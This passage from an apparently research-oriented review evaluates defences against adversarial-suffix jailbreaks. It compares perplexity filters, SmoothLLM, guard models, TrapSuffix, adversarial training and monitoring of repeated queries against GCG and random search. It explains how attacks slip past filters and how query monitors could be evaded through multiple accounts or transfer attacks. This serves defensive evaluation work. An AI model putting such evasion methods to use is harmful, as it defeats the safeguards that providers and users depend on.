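and the filter rejects the prompt if any stretch exceeds 38,276. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 200 and an odd pair 1 in a million. A stretch with one odd pair, perhaps from a typing mistake, has a perplexity of about 700. With four odd pairs it reaches about 26,000 and still passes, but with five it reaches 88,000 and fails. The filter therefore tolerates mistakes and unusual names, and it also leaves an attacker some room.

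Random search can use that room, so its average success rate fell by only seven percentage points when Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to the filter. The rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama-3.1-8B. The unadapted attack on Llama-3.1-8B already used fairly common token pairs, so the filter had little to remove.

A stricter limit works better but rejects more ordinary text. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate when the limit let through only 95% of natural text instead of 99.9%. If a service received a million ordinary prompts a day, the stricter limit would reject about 50,000 of them and the looser one about 1,000.

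Even the looser limit can be unusable in some languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 plain requests, with no suffix, the filter rejected one request in English, but 69% in Finnish, 60% in Hungarian, 38% in French and 29% in German. They attribute this partly to some languages having many word forms, which produce more rare token pairs. Russian also has many word forms, but the filter rejected only 1% of the Russian requests, so this can't be the whole explanation. A provider would need to build and calibrate the filter on text in every language its users write.

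The defender can also compute perplexity with the target model instead of a table of pair counts. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, adapted random search succeeded 62% of the time against either kind of filter, but the model-based filter raised the median compute by a factor of about 4.5. Boreiko and colleagues warn that this can make a model look safer than it is, because a tester with a fixed budget may run out of compute before the attack succeeds.

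### Filters and guard models tested with both attacks

In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with several existing ones. They ran five attacks, including GCG and random search with its template, on 100 requests to each of three open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-13B. The table averages the success rates over the three models.

| Defence | How it works | GCG | Random search with template |
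|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% | 85% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable prompts | 5% | 85% |
| SmoothLLM | Randomly alters characters in copies of the prompt and combines the responses | 4% | 51% |
| Llama Guard | A second model screens the prompt | 12% | 40% |
| WildGuard | A second model screens the prompt | 0% | 0% |
| TrapSuffix | Fine-tuning changes the loss | 2% (untraced only) | 2% (untraced only) |

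In Du and colleagues' test, the perplexity filter worked well against GCG but stopped none of the successful random search attacks, so testing it only with GCG would have been misleading. Boreiko and colleagues' filter, which checks eight tokens at a time, stopped almost all suffixes from unadapted random search. The template may explain the difference. If Du and colleagues' filter averaged over the whole prompt, the long, readable template would have hidden an improbable suffix that an eight-token check would still find.

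The random search in this test was also very short. Du and colleagues allowed five iterations per attempt and up to five attempts, while Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 iterations per run. Such a short search can't have contributed much, so most of the 85% probably came from the template and the starting suffix. The last column therefore shows how the defences handle a strong ready-made prompt rather than a long search.

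This also limits what the test shows about SmoothLLM. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* identifies randomised models as the most likely to defeat the gradient-free attacks of its time, presumably because random variation hides small improvements. SmoothLLM lowered the success rate of random search from 85% to 3% on Llama-3 but only from 77% to 69% on Vicuna. The search ran for only five iterations, so the randomness had little to disrupt.

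The guard models check the prompt for harmful content, so an attack has to get past the guard as well as jailbreak the target. WildGuard blocked every successful prompt from both attacks, using about 2.3 seconds and 29 gigabytes of memory. But neither attack targeted it. A search can also target the guard, as Hayase and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's moderation API did, but a guard that returns no scores gives the search less information.

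*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests that companies with frontier models probably use guard models as well as refusal training. If so, success rates on open models without a guard may overstate how often the same suffix would work against a commercial service.

### TrapSuffix: leading the search to a dead end

TrapSuffix, which a later version of the paper calls Snare, changes the loss that the attacker measures. Du and colleagues choose 100 rare strings as traps. They then generate random suffixes, make a copy of each with a trap in it, and fine-tune a small set of added weights towards four goals:

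1. The copy with the trap should have a lower attack loss than the original suffix, so that a search drifts towards traps.
2. The copy's loss should still be high enough that reaching a trap doesn't produce a jailbreak.
3. According to the token gradient, a trap should look like the best replacement.
4. After a trap, the model should prefer a harmless reply that isn't a refusal. An attacker who checks only for refusal phrases will then stop too early.

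Training on ordinary instructions is meant to keep the model useful.

The first two goals seem to conflict, since one lowers the loss of a trap relative to other suffixes and the other raises it. If $\ell_T$ is the loss with the trap, $\ell_R$ the loss of the random suffix and $\gamma$ a margin, their sum is, apart from a constant,

$$\max(0,\ \ell_T-\ell_R+\gamma)-\ell_T .$$

While the first term is positive, $\ell_T$ cancels out, leaving $\gamma-\ell_R$, so training raises the loss of the random suffix. Once the gap between the two losses exceeds the margin $\gamma$, training raises the loss of the trap instead. Training therefore makes all suffixes less effective while keeping the traps slightly more attractive than the rest.

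This defence should hinder random search as well as GCG, because it changes the loss. Only its third goal is specific to gradients. When Du and colleagues removed each goal in turn, GCG still failed on all 25 requests, which suggests that the defence doesn't depend on misleading the gradient. The evidence is weak, though, because GCG had succeeded on only four of the 25 without any defence.

The abstract of Du and colleagues' paper gives an average success rate below 0.01%, but the results show 0.01 as a fraction, which is 1%. This figure also leaves out successful jailbreaks whose prompts contain a trap, because Du and colleagues count these as traced. Across all 1,500 attempts, the model gave a harmful answer 124 times, or about 8%, and 109 of those prompts contained a trap. An attack designed to transfer between models accounted for 91 of the 124.

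| Attack | Successes without the defence | Successes with it | Of these, traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 of 300 | 9 of 300 | 4 |
| Random search with template | 256 of 300 | 15 of 300 | 10 |

Ordinary prompts can also be traced, because the threshold is zero and one trap is enough to flag a prompt. For Vicuna, Du and colleagues' figures imply that at least about one in ten ordinary texts would exceed the threshold. The harmful training questions also came from the benchmark used for testing, so the model may have learned to resist those particular requests.

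The fall from 256 successes to 15 may have happened because a prompt prepared for the original model stopped working once fine-tuning changed the weights. Du and colleagues found that the transfer attack's suffixes, made for the original models, had a success rate of zero on the fine-tuned ones. The fall doesn't show that random search gets trapped, because the search ran for only a few iterations and had little chance to reach a trap.

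The tests with attackers who knew about the defence used only GCG, and only on Qwen-2.5-7B. In one test, the attacker avoided every trap, and in another the search ran for up to 4,000 iterations. GCG never succeeded, but the first test had only 25 requests, so its result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. GCG was also weak on this model before the defence, succeeding 28% of the time, compared with 94% for templated random search. A full-length random search on the defended model would have been a much harder test.

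### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to respond correctly to adversarial inputs, which changes the responses that every search measures, with or without gradients. For example, R2D2, a model trained this way, was vulnerable mainly to a prompt in a different format rather than to gradient-free search.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* trained classifiers in rounds, adding 200 new GCG attacks to the training pool each time. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5%. The training also protected the classifiers against BEAST, though the pool contained no BEAST attacks.

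Training on random suffixes protected much less well against GCG. It lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models less. Training on GCG, the stronger attack, therefore worked better in these tests, but it failed to protect against adversarial tokens placed at the start of the prompt instead of the end.

The attacker also had an advantage in compute. At each model size, when the defender doubled training compute, the attacker needed less than twice the attack compute to keep the same success rate. Larger models took more compute to attack, so the balance could eventually favour the defender if that trend continues.

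He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make the training cheaper. Their method, like the latent adversarial training it builds on, doesn't search for harmful tokens. It shifts the model's internal values in whichever direction most increases the classification error, then trains the model to give the right label anyway. The weights of the original model stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small correction to the internal values $h$ of the last 20 tokens:

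$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh).$$

Here $R$ selects 64 directions in a space of thousands of dimensions. The correction replaces the values of $h$ along those directions with learned ones, $Wh+b$, and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. The method trains at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model has and uses about 30% less compute per step than full latent training.

The next table gives attack success rates on film reviews, which the models had to label as positive or negative.

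| Model | Attack | No defence | Low-rank training | Full latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random tokens | 93% | 5% | 0% |
| | GCG | 97% | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Random tokens | 98% | 38% | 6% |
| | GCG | 99% | 26% | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Random tokens | 73% | 14% | 1% |
| | GCG | 97% | 33% | 14% |

Low-rank training helped against both attacks but was consistently weaker than the full version. On Qwen, random tokens beat GCG by 12 points, despite using only 500 tests per review to GCG's 1,280. For an image classifier, this would suggest gradient masking. He et al. offer another explanation: random suffixes exploit a tendency to label negative reviews as positive, which GCG didn't fully expose. GCG also had only ten iterations and changed one token in each, while the random attack drew a new ten-token suffix every time. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

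A random search that kept each improvement it found might have done better than 38% on Qwen and 5% on Llama. He and colleagues also leave chat models to future work, so these results don't show whether the method would make jailbreaks harder.

### Monitoring for a search in progress

A search through an API sends many nearly identical prompts. If random search changes four of 25 suffix tokens at a time, the request, the template and the other 21 tokens stay the same between queries. A provider could store fingerprints of each account's recent prompts and slow or block an account that sends too many close matches. The provider doesn't need to know how the attacker chooses the changes. This defence affects gradient-free search most because it may need thousands of queries.

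Choosing a limit on similar queries is difficult. A developer who classifies customer messages also sends thousands of prompts that differ only in a short passage, so the monitor would have to look for other signs, such as a changing passage that makes no sense. A limit of 1,000 similar queries would interrupt a search that needs 10,000, but not one that starts from a good suffix and finishes within 200. Attackers can get around this limit, like any other cap on queries, by using several accounts, and a transfer attack leaves almost nothing to detect.

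### Why each defence needs both kinds of search

Testing a defence with only one kind of search can hide a weakness. Testing only with GCG would have hidden the perplexity filter's weakness in Du and colleagues' comparison, and testing only with random tokens would have hidden the weakness of He and colleagues' Llama classifier. Nasr and colleagues argued more generally in 2025 that researchers should evaluate each defence with attacks adapted to it.

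To test a suffix defence, evaluators should run both gradient-guided GCG and random search on the defended model, with the same template, starting suffix and number of tests. The random search should keep each change that improves the suffix and run for thousands of iterations. If the defence adds randomness, the attacker should be able to average repeated measurements. If GCG's success rate then falls much further than that of random search, the defence is probably interfering with the gradient while leaving the model vulnerable. If both rates fall, the defence may have made good suffixes rarer, or both searches may have stopped too early. Longer runs can show whether they stopped too early.
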